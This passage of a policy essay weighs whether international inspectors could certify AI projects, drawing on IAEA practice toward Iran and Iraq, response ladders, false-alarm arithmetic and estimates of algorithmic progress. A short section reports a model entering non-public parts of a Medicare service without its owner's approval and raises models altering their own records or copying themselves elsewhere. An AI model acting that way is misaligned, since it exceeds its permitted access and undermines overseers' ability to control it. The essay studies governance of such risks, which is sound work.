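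The Jewish Press' December 2 editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) takes the opposing view, calling transparency "the surest protection against attack". History partly supports this, since the open attacks came after Iran had restricted inspections and built up its stockpile. But Iran was much more transparent in 2018, when the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal and restored sanctions. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi now asks what an agreement would be worth if war resumed two months later, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

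In September, the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such step in 20 years. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any penalty. Talks between Washington and Tehran have stalled over Iran's uranium.

### Good detection and failed protection

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the bombing of Iran to consider what an AI inspectorate could achieve. He thinks such a body would need access to data centers and a reputation for neutral expertise. He argues that "bombs are still falling" even though the IAEA largely had both access and such a reputation, and hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran.

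He still favors an IAEA for AI. Almost everyone wants to prevent AI from escaping control or helping people make biological weapons, so governments might agree on minimum standards and let inspectors check compliance. That would reassure each country that its rivals were taking basic precautions. He also thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But inspectors could not tell governments how to respond to a country that broke the rules or to a danger the rules did not cover.

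Brundage calls another difficulty the "last mile" problem. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than they can detect a decision to build a bomb. With AI, they might track the ten largest data centers but miss a company's decision to turn off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. The JCPOA was meant to leave about a year for diplomacy if Iran rushed for a bomb. But Brundage says a critical change in an AI project might take hours or even seconds, although the most dangerous work could take months. He suggests AI systems might help inspectors keep up, but says nobody knows how well this would work.

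His account fits most of the other cases, although the IAEA's neutrality is no longer as widely accepted as it was. Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Even an inspectorate trusted by rival states can lose the trust of the party it inspects once bombing starts.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in American and Russian missile inspections, IAEA inspections with an Additional Protocol, or the worldwide sensors that monitor for nuclear tests. These are the strongest systems of their kinds. The sensors detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker also finds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards.

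Baker counts a failure only when inspectors miss a serious violation, not when a country they judged correctly is attacked, so his finding is compatible with Brundage's. A finding can protect the inspected party only if it is accurate, the rival believes it, and the rival is worried about what the inspectors checked. Cheney did not believe the IAEA in 2003, and Israel in 1981 was worried about something the agency had not been asked to judge. Even if a finding meets all three conditions, the rival may attack for another reason.

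Baker acknowledges that the detection record has limits. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the weaker system of comprehensive agreements without an Additional Protocol. After Israel bombed a building in Syria, the IAEA took several years to conclude that it had very likely been a reactor. The Additional Protocol has a much shorter record, and Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program with one in force. The record would also omit any programs that nobody has discovered.

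Baker was also writing in 2023, before inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. The agency had lost access and reported this openly, rather than overlooking a violation. But if Iran were secretly turning the uranium into bombs, its neighbors would be in as much danger as if the agency had overlooked one.

### How much the cases can prove

The main cases fall into four groups.

| Inspectors' finding at the time | Rivals attacked | Rivals did not openly attack |
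|---|---|---|
| No violation found | Iraq in 1981, 1991 and 2003 | South Africa after 1993; Iran from 2016 to 2018 |
| Violation found | Iran in 2025 | North Korea in 1993–94 |

Seven cases are too few to estimate how much a reassuring finding lowers the risk of attack. Three of them concern the same country, and the 1991 war was fought over Kuwait.

The cases are also unrepresentative, because historians study crises. Suppose governments considered attacking 20 suspected countries, and reassuring findings dissuaded them in 12 cases. Those 12 might leave no public record, since officials seldom announce attacks they decide against. Anyone counting only the other eight would conclude that findings never worked, though they had worked 60% of the time. The safety of countries that aren't in crisis isn't evidence that findings prevent attacks either. The IAEA issues reassuring conclusions about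 well over a hundred countries each year, and almost none of them are attacked, but few had a rival that was considering an attack.

Another limit is that the attackers were much stronger than their targets. Israel and the United States could bomb Iraq without fearing a comparable reply. North Korea could threaten enormous damage to Seoul, and Washington negotiated. The United States and China could badly harm each other, so fear of retaliation might protect an inspected AI project even if nobody believed the certificate. A certificate might also have more influence between equals, because a government that fears war may welcome a reason not to start one. The American and Soviet missile inspections partly support this, but neither side was threatening to bomb the factories that its inspectors visited.

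## From an anomaly to deterrent action

When inspectors find something they can't explain, someone has to decide what it means and how to respond. A certificate can restrain a rival only if both sides have agreed beforehand on the steps between an anomaly and an attack. The IAEA has such a procedure, although the agency has no power to use force.

### The IAEA's path to the Security Council

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, distinguishes discrepancies, which are inconsistencies that the state and the IAEA can readily resolve, from anomalies, which might indicate diversion or misuse of a plant or might prevent the agency from drawing a conclusion. If an anomaly stays unresolved, the agency may report it to its 35-country Board of Governors.

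| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Identify a discrepancy or anomaly | Inspectors and analysts |
| Ask the state to explain | The agency's staff |
| Request a special inspection | The Director General, after consulting the state |
| Demand urgent action from the state | The Board |
| Find non-compliance, or an inability to verify | The Board |
| Report the state to the Security Council | The Board |
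| Impose sanctions or authorize force | The Security Council, where five states have a veto |

The agency has used special inspections only twice. Romania's new government invited one in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

Under the IAEA Statute, the Board must call on a non-compliant state to correct its violation and must report the state to the Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the full membership can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote.

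The model safeguards agreement allows the Board to report a state when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", because its drafters expected that inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion. The Board must first consider how much assurance the inspections gave and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson argues that the Board still can't conclude there was diversion just because the agency couldn't rule it out, and that the evidence must make diversion more likely than not. But if a state obstructs the inspectors, the Board can find it non-compliant without deciding whether it diverted anything.

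*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) reports that no case had yet followed the direct route set out in the Statute. The Board took less than three months to act on Libya, which had volunteered its secrets in December 2003, and seven weeks to report North Korea after asking for the special inspection. It took about three years to find Syria non-compliant after receiving intelligence about the bombed reactor. In Iran's first case, the Board took three years after the country's secret plants were exposed to find it non-compliant, in 2005, and another four months to report it to the Security Council. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran non-compliant but left the timing of its report open. It reported Iran 15 months later, in a resolution that also backed a diplomatic settlement, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*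 (2026).

The Board also declined to find South Korea and Egypt non-compliant when they failed to declare nuclear material or activities in the 2000s, although it considered the breaches serious. Carlson attributes such reporting failures to problems like poor training and weak regulators that lack enough independence.

### A response ladder for certified projects

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains the most detailed procedure for AI. A government that suspects a violation notifies the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this step, allows ten days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as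 they leave. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to military strikes.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) sketches a milder sequence for an agency that would certify compliance using security features in chips. The agency would look more closely at a project if the project's computing didn't match its declaration, it missed a scheduled report, a credible outsider reported a violation, or a training run exceeded an agreed size. A violator would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If the violator failed to fix it, the agency would suspend its certification, restricting its connections to other certified infrastructure. Serious or repeated violations would go to an international enforcement body, and governments might respond with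 export controls. The proposal stops short of sabotage because it is meant to govern openly available models, not to stop a rival's project.

A ladder for certificates could combine the two. In this version, the deadlines for clarification and access come from the draft treaty, and the rest is illustrative.

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed | Status of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Inspectors inform the owner and the rival | Immediately | Valid |
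| Clarification | The owner explains | 5 days | Valid |
| Short-notice visit | Inspectors check the site | Access within 24 hours | Valid |
| Suspension | The head of the inspectorate | After a failed check or refused visit | Suspended, but still bars attack |
| Agreed remedy | The owner halts the work and inspectors confirm it | 14 days, renewable | Suspended, but still bars attack |
| Withdrawal | A council of the governments involved | By a fixed date | Ended |
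| Threatened action | The rival government | Its own decision | None |

If suspension immediately allowed the rival to attack, the later stages would serve no purpose. The rival would have to promise not to attack during a suspension, at least for a fixed period, while inspectors find out what happened.

A verified halt makes that promise easier to keep. The draft treaty already requires owners to power off chips when inspectors can't get enough assurance about their use, and inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. The project can't use the chips to advance while they are off, so the rival loses less by waiting. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, shutting down the 100,000-chip cluster for 14 days would cost about $67 million. Replacing the chips after a strike would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. But a halt would not stop a copy of the model from running elsewhere, so the rival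 would also want evidence that no copy had left the site.

### How the ladder meets MAIM's own

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation in four steps, starting with spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings. The second step is covert sabotage, which could include stealing weights, quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Physical strikes come third, followed by large attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

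Certification would probably have to allow spying, since neither government is likely to give it up and each would use it to check the inspectors' work. Covert sabotage is harder to accommodate. It is appealing partly because training runs are unpredictable, so the victim may blame bad luck. The owner of a certified project could therefore never be sure that its rival was keeping its promise to leave the project alone.

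Sabotage could also make a compliant project appear to be cheating. If a rival secretly made a tenth of the project's chips unreliable, inspectors would see more failed checks, unexplained restarts and lost computing time. The rival could then demand that the inspectorate withdraw the certificate because of damage the rival itself had done. Inspectors would need the authority to investigate possible sabotage as well as cheating, and the agreement would have to ban covert attacks on certified projects as clearly as open ones.

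If a state acts openly after a certificate has ended, the project's owner at least knows what demand to respond to. In the draft treaty, a state that takes Protective Actions must publicly name its targets, explain its purpose and list the conditions for stopping. This disclosure would probably come too late to prevent retaliation, but it restores part of the assurance that deterrence needs.

### What one alarm is worth

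Suppose there are 1,000 certified projects and 2% of them cheat. Inspectors run a check that detects 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of compliant projects. The chance that a flagged project is cheating is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

| | Cheating | Compliant | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certified projects | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by one check | 18 | 49 | 27% |
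| Flagged by two independent checks | About 16 | About 2.5 | 87% |

If rivals attacked every project on its first alarm, 49 of the 67 attacks would hit compliant owners. The check is fairly accurate, but compliant projects so outnumber cheats that even a small error rate makes most alarms false.

If a second independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability that the project is cheating rises to 87%. If the second check clears the project, the probability falls to about 4%. Under Carlson's standard, cheating must be more likely than not, so one alarm would be too weak to support a finding but two would be enough. However, if two alarms were required, inspectors would catch only 81% of cheaters instead of 90%.

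The improvement shrinks if the checks share a weakness, as in the search for hidden projects. If both relied on the same faulty power meter, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms. There would then be only about a 40% chance that a project that failed both was cheating. Inspectors who got a suspicious power reading would do better to recount chips or recompute a sample of the work than to read the meter again.

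The better the threat of sabotage deters cheating, the less likely it is that an alarm indicates cheating. If only 0.5% of projects cheated, a single alarm would indicate cheating just 8% of the time. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely, as they did at the plutonium plant. With monthly checks, a compliant project would again have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and under a rule of attacking on the first alarm, that would be its p in the deterrence inequality. If the rule required a second independent check to confirm the alarm, the chance would fall to about 3%.

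These figures don't prove that a rival would wait. Flagged projects include 18 cheats for every 49 compliant projects, so a government would still rather attack on the first alarm than do nothing if it thought sparing a cheater was at least 2.7 times as bad as hitting a compliant project. A government that feared permanent domination might easily think so. The better argument for waiting is that a government can run another check before it chooses, and a verified halt limits what the project can do in the meantime.

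### Automatic consequences and political judgment

If owners expect a council to argue for months, they may think they can finish a forbidden project before anyone acts. In the 15 months between the Board's latest finding on Iran and its report to the Security Council, the 100,000-chip cluster could have completed its 87-day training run five times. An automatic response removes that hope, but it also gives no one a chance to catch a false alarm.

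The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included an unusually automatic penalty. If one of the parties complained of serious non-performance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025. That November, the British ambassador told the IAEA's Board that six earlier resolutions were back in force (Kitsell, 2025). Iran, Russia and China disputed this, so even an automatic penalty needed governments willing to enforce it.

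*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses adopting "generic resolutions" before a crisis, which would not affect states in good standing. Adopting them requires a clear definition of non-compliance. Findlay doubts that careful definitions can settle marginal cases and argues that the process can't be "machine-like and automatic". He wants the agency to leave room for unforeseen diplomatic and technical solutions.

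For AI certificates, the choice should probably depend on whether a mistake can be undone. Closer monitoring, suspension and a short halt could follow automatically from agreed triggers, because the inspectorate can reverse them with tolerable disruption. Gomes applies a similar principle to chips that miss a compliance check-in, which would lose some capabilities but not shut down. An attack is much harder to reverse, particularly if the owner retaliates, so it should never follow from an instrument reading alone.

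Discretion can still fail at the early stages if the suspected country has a veto. The draft treaty's Executive Council begins with only the United States and China as members and must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes against it within 12 hours. With the same rule in a two-member council, both governments would have to object to stop an inspection. They would then need some other protection against frivolous requests, such as the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

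### Who would control the use of force

Governments are unlikely to let an inspectorate decide whether they may attack. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. Their draft lets a state take Protective Actions as a last resort, on credible evidence. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and if the attacker sat on the Council, it would help judge its own attack.

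The draft's least believable provision may be its request that states not treat measured Protective Actions as provocations or retaliate against them. It is hard to imagine Washington accepting a Chinese missile strike on an American data center as ordinary treaty enforcement, or Beijing accepting the reverse. The legal basis is also disputed. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many lawyers reject strikes against a danger that is still developing.

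A shared off-switch could make some attacks unnecessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists one as a measure that could stabilize MAIM, and Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips. A government that could use the switch alone could cripple its rival's economy over an unrelated dispute, but if both governments had to agree, the chips' owner could refuse. Gomes would require several parties to authorize any remote restriction, which protects owners better but would be slow when the parties disagree.

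The two governments might accept a more modest limit. Each would still decide for itself whether to use force, but would promise to wait for the clarification and the visit, show the inspectorate its evidence, and accept a verified halt in place of an attack. The inspectorate would influence when a government acted and what it knew, but could not veto an attack. Only the fear of retaliation and of losing protection for its own projects would compel a government to keep this promise.

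Even this role would put inspectors under pressure. If the word "violation" would trigger a threat of bombing, inspectors might avoid it even when the evidence justified it, or a rival might press them to use it too soon. Since 2003 the IAEA's staff have not felt obliged to use the term "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay supports this because it leaves the judgment to the governments on the Board. AI inspectors could similarly report that 3% of a site's computing was unexplained and that its owner had closed one hall, and leave the council to decide whether this was a violation.

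### Ambiguous cases

A power meter that stops for ten minutes is probably broken. If a backup meter and the network records match the declaration, inspectors can log a discrepancy and have the owner replace the meter. If every instrument failed for seven hours, the cluster could have reached the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit, so inspectors would need to visit even if the cause looked innocent.

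A refused visit is more serious, but the owner may have a reason. The model safeguards agreement allows temporary restrictions on access, and Carlson gives the example of a major safety problem. The state and the agency must then promptly find another way for inspectors to do their work. An AI owner dealing with a fire could offer live camera views and cut power to the affected hall. If the owner refused every alternative, the inspectorate should suspend the certificate, but it still should not assume that the owner cheated. If 60% of cheaters and 10% of compliant owners would refuse a visit, a refusal would raise the chance of cheating from 2% to only about 11%.

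The rule for late reports should not reward owners for staying silent. When a state fails to declare nuclear material, Carlson recommends presuming that the omission may be part of a diversion plan unless the state shows otherwise. Inspectors could treat a late accident report the same way and ask what the owner could have gained from the delay. But if an owner lost its certificate for any late report, an owner who had missed the deadline would have a strong reason never to report. A better rule would require extra inspections for lateness and suspend certificates only for concealment. The American–Chinese incident channel can't yet support such a rule, since neither government has said publicly which incidents it must report.

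A model may also act without its owner's approval. EconoTimes reports that during an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. If a certified model did this to a rival's defense ministry, the rival might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the owner. Inspectors could examine the model's instructions and records to find out whether anyone had ordered it, provided the model had not altered them.

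The answer would matter more for assigning blame than for the immediate response. MAIM is partly a response to the danger of losing control of AI, so an owner's innocence would not reassure its rivals. The owner should halt the model in either case. An owner that contained the model and reported the incident promptly should be able to regain its certificate quickly. Attacking the owner's data center might make matters worse if the model had already copied itself elsewhere, because the owner's staff and equipment could be needed to trace the copies.

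### Losing access and regaining a certificate

The IAEA's treatment of Iran shows how to separate a loss of access from proof of cheating. Al-Monitor (2026) treats the lack of access to the bombed sites as a separate concern from the Board's earlier finding of non-compliance. An AI inspectorate could suspend a certificate as soon as it lost the access it needed to support it, while still stating that it had no evidence of a violation.

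The reason inspectors lost access should determine what happens next. If the owner expelled them, the period in which rivals had promised not to attack could run out. If a rival's bombing or hacking drove them away, that period should be extended; otherwise the rival could create its own excuse for further attacks. If neither side was responsible, as after an earthquake, a verified halt could preserve the situation until inspectors returned. In every case, suspicion should still grow with the length of the gap, because its cause doesn't limit what the owner could have done during it.

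To restore the certificate, inspectors would need to explain the original anomaly, recount the chips, check the records of work done during the gap and retest the current models. They could then issue a short-term certificate with more frequent checks. If the weights had been unmonitored on a connected machine, inspectors could not certify that they had never left the site.

The owner also needs to know in advance what it must do to have a suspended certificate restored. If restoration required the rival's consent, the rival could keep a harmless project suspended indefinitely, and owners would have less reason to accept a halt. The inspectorate could instead publish its technical conditions and restore the certificate once the owner met them, unless both governments objected.

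## Whether certification can keep up with software

Every stage of a response takes time, and a certificate is useful to a rival only if

detection time + response time < conversion time.

The conversion time is how long an owner would need to turn a certified project into a threatening one. Daley raises the same issue when he asks whether detection under his imagined American–Chinese agreement would come soon enough to be useful. The IAEA can base its timeliness goals on conversion times because the chemistry of plutonium does not change. For AI, the conversion time depends on what the owner changes, and better chips and software keep shortening it.

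Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the deadlines for an explanation and a visit add up to about six days, even if a sensor detects the problem at once.

| Change to a certified project | Shortest time |
|---|---|
| Train the trillion-weight model on 100,000 chips | 87 days |
| Train the same model on 1.5 million such chips | 6 days |
| Copy a terabyte of weights at 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
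| Train an existing model further, with 10^23 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 42 minutes |
| Move an approved model from customer service to AI research | Minutes, if the software is ready |

Monthly inspections would catch the 87-day run at least 51 days before it ended. But the largest known data center already has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A run there could finish just as the inspectors arrived, and the other changes would be complete long before then.

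Skeptics argue that software can change too quickly for certification to keep up. An owner could pass a test on Monday, improve the model on Tuesday and send a copy to another site on Wednesday. Two researchers could pass on a better training method in a conversation, which cameras would not detect. The certificate would then be out of date, but rivals would still be keeping their promise to leave the project alone. Better algorithms would also let the owner do more each month with the same permitted computing. On this view, certification does more harm than good because it gives the owner protected time in which to cheat.

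### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Suppose a certificate attests that a project has done no training run above 10^25 FLOP. Gomes notes that the European Union's AI Act uses this figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

10^25 ÷ g^t.

If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. If efficiency grows sixteenfold each year, it would take about 4 × 10^22, so a project just within the compute limit could match a model that would have needed 256 times as much compute two years earlier.

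Estimates of g differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and co-authors studied 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, close to a factor of three a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about three, based on the falling price of running models after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition.

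In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks on a single scale and estimated a factor of six. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, they needed to know how much extra compute helps when the training method stays the same. They had suitable data for only three model families, and the answer ranged from one to 50 across them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI's technical governance team, gives the highest of the main estimates. For each of several levels of ability, the team drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by about 60 on a weighted average. Allowing for other evidence, the team expected a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

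In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the method seemed unreliable because its results for individual levels ranged from about two to 30,000. The critic attributed this spread to two models that had used a lot of compute for their ability. The post's author removed both and still got a median of 16, and the critic withdrew that explanation but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, both thought the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would likely be roughly thirteen times lower a year later.

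In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He warns that the evidence is poor and that his guess might change from day to day.

| Yearly factor | Who estimates it | Compute that replaces 10^25 FLOP after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and co-authors in 2024 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
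| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figures measure the rate of catching up, which means reproducing an ability that some model already has. That rate indicates how soon a small or hidden cluster could match a known dangerous model. A rival also wants to know how soon a certified project could build a dangerous model before anyone else has, while staying within its compute limit, and that kind of progress may be much slower.

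Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell about 50-fold over roughly two years. These results suggest that a limit on large training runs would slow the leaders considerably but do little to stop others from reaching abilities the leaders already had. A FLOP limit is also imprecise, since a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold.

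Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 and removes the part that depends on scale, which leaves a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. At that rate, software gains would take about 26 years to weaken a compute threshold by a factor of ten.

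Relying on such a low figure would be rash, because researchers extrapolated it from small experiments to runs 100,000 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds another reason for caution. In the usual model, capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute, so better algorithms keep raising capability even when compute stays fixed. In the paper's extreme alternative, capability stops rising once algorithms outgrow the available compute. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing, and a treaty that capped those budgets would give them a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

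### Improvements after the test

A developer can also improve a model without repeating its pre-training. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual post-training techniques usually improve a model as much as five to 30 times more training compute would, and that the gain for early reasoning models was equivalent to about ten times more compute on some science and mathematics tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, 1% is 10^23 FLOP, which would take 42 minutes according to the first table. Preparing the data and finding out what works take far longer, but an owner could do that before the inspectors came.

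Giving a model better tools or more time to think doesn't change its weights, so their hash would still match the certificate. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats extra computing at run time as a separate loophole in training limits. It warns that a limit on run-time computing would also become less effective over time, because efficiency gains reduce the computing a highly capable model needs. A certificate could cap the number of copies and the length of their reasoning, but inspectors would have to keep lowering both caps.

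*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a partial answer. If a model needs a lot of run-time computing to become dangerous, only large clusters can supply that computing, and inspectors may already be watching them.

### Theft, distillation and open release

Withdrawing a model's certificate does not undo copies already made, and neither does an order to delete them. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. An owner who had deleted every copy would have no way to prove it. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves more at intervals. Even with tamper-proof logs, an owner might recover the weights by measuring physical signals that the hardware gives off.

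A competitor can also imitate a model without taking its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and developers commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the whole collection would be about 64 gigabytes. That is a small fraction of the size of the weights, so a bandwidth cap designed to keep the weights inside would not stop it.

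Distillation saves a follower a great deal of compute. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, it preserved 97% of a model's capabilities using 3% of the original training compute. But distillation alone does not take the follower beyond the model it imitates, so if the certified model was safely below the danger level, the imitation probably is too, at least until its new owner improves it.

People don't need to copy a closed model if they can download an equally capable open one. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost half, so the true lag could be closer to eight months. Even then, if a closed model reached a certificate's capability limit in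 January, anyone might be able to download an open model that matched it by September. The lag could grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their best models.

Once the owner of a certified model publishes its weights, inspectors can no longer tell who is running the model or how they have changed it. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Inspectors could still confirm what the owner's data center was doing. A rival would have less reason to sabotage that site, since the model would survive elsewhere, but more reason to worry about every other site with enough chips. A useful certificate would then have to deal mainly with the chips and the work they do, and only secondarily with which model they run.

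### What the replies achieve

The best reply to the argument about copying is that a copy needs chips to run. A few chips can run one copy, but the 12,000 copies in the earlier accounting example would need about 6,000 chips, and experiments to improve the model would need more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A thief with 100 chips could do harm with a stolen model, perhaps by hacking, but would struggle to start an intelligence recursion. The reply holds only if inspectors know where most of the chips are.

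Electronic monitoring addresses part of the argument about speed. A nuclear inspector may wait weeks between checks, while a power meter or network tap could raise an alarm within seconds. But fast detection achieves little if a six-day procedure has to follow, so the affected chips would have to stop first and the owner explain afterwards. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing the 100,000-chip cluster for an hour would cost about $200,000, in addition to the disruption for customers. An owner could accept a few false alarms a year at that price. A pause cannot bring back weights that have already been copied elsewhere, so inspectors have to rely on preventing copying.

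Short-lived certificates and scheduled revisions deal with gradual change. If a certificate expires every few months, an improvement that inspectors missed will not stay protected for long. Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve keeps an old limit from gradually coming to permit something dangerous.

### AI research inside a compliant data center

None of these replies deals fully with an owner who uses a certified site to automate AI research. Such an owner already has the chips, and the research could pass every compute check. The inspectorate would then renew each short-term certificate on schedule, and a lower training limit would have no effect until the research had produced something worth training.

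It is uncertain how quickly this could become dangerous. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software used to make better AI systems. If the loop can accelerate without more chips, limits on hardware would not stop it. In the usual model, doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When r is above one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. It slows when r is below one. According to Epoch AI, estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

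Ho thinks a shortage of training compute would probably hold such a loop back. He gives about a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, software efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on another possible limit, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of virtual researchers and combining their results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are also unsure how much automation would speed up progress, but they caution that it could do so rapidly and with little warning.

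Inspectors might notice the acceleration in test scores. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data. When every leading model began improving twice as fast, their method detected the change within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when there had been none. Two to three months might be quick enough if algorithms improve tenfold a year, since a tenfold safety margin would last a year, or six months at double the pace. If algorithms improve 100,000-fold a year, the margin would be gone in about ten weeks, possibly before anyone had noticed the acceleration.

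A certificate would therefore have to restrict the research itself. The AI Futures Project's rule would do this by allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. It would slow the loop but not stop it, because the older models could still do research.

### Validity, revision and unaccounted compute

How often the parties need to revise a threshold depends on its safety margin. If they set it m times below the dangerous level and efficiency improves by a factor of g a year, the margin lasts

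log m ÷ log g years.

If software improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a tenfold margin lasts 12 months. It lasts about seven months at 50-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, and about five at 200-fold, the top of MIRI's. Since nobody knows the true rate, a cautious inspectorate would plan for the fast end and review the limit every three months. It would also need authority to act between reviews if its evaluators saw research speeding up.

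A certificate should not outlast the limit it depends on, so three months is a reasonable maximum for the site and its chips. Without continuous monitoring, checks would have to be more frequent. Subtracting a six-day response from the 87-day run leaves 81 days between checks at the 100,000-chip cluster, and almost no time at the largest data center. The part of the certificate covering a model's abilities would have to expire sooner if the owner changed the weights or gave the model more powerful tools. Developers who update their models every week would need an agreed set of quick tests for small changes and full evaluations for large ones.

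The tolerable share of unaccounted compute is the compute needed for the smallest dangerous training run divided by all the compute the site could perform while the gap went unexplained. For the 100,000-chip cluster and the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, that share is about 1% over one month. But an owner could save the partly trained model and continue training it the next month, hidden by the same gap. Over a year, the tolerable share falls to about 0.08%. Another year of tenfold software progress would reduce it to 0.008%.

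The 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve in company audits is far too large for this purpose. Random recomputation comes closer, but it covers only recorded work.

### Which proposals meet the condition on paper

For new training runs, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to keeping up with software. It sets low compute limits and restricts research that would weaken them. It also lets inspectors examine runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the treaty's technical body can follow algorithmic progress and adjust the limits. The six-day procedure is too slow for the quickest changes, though the draft's rule on switching off unverified chips would help.

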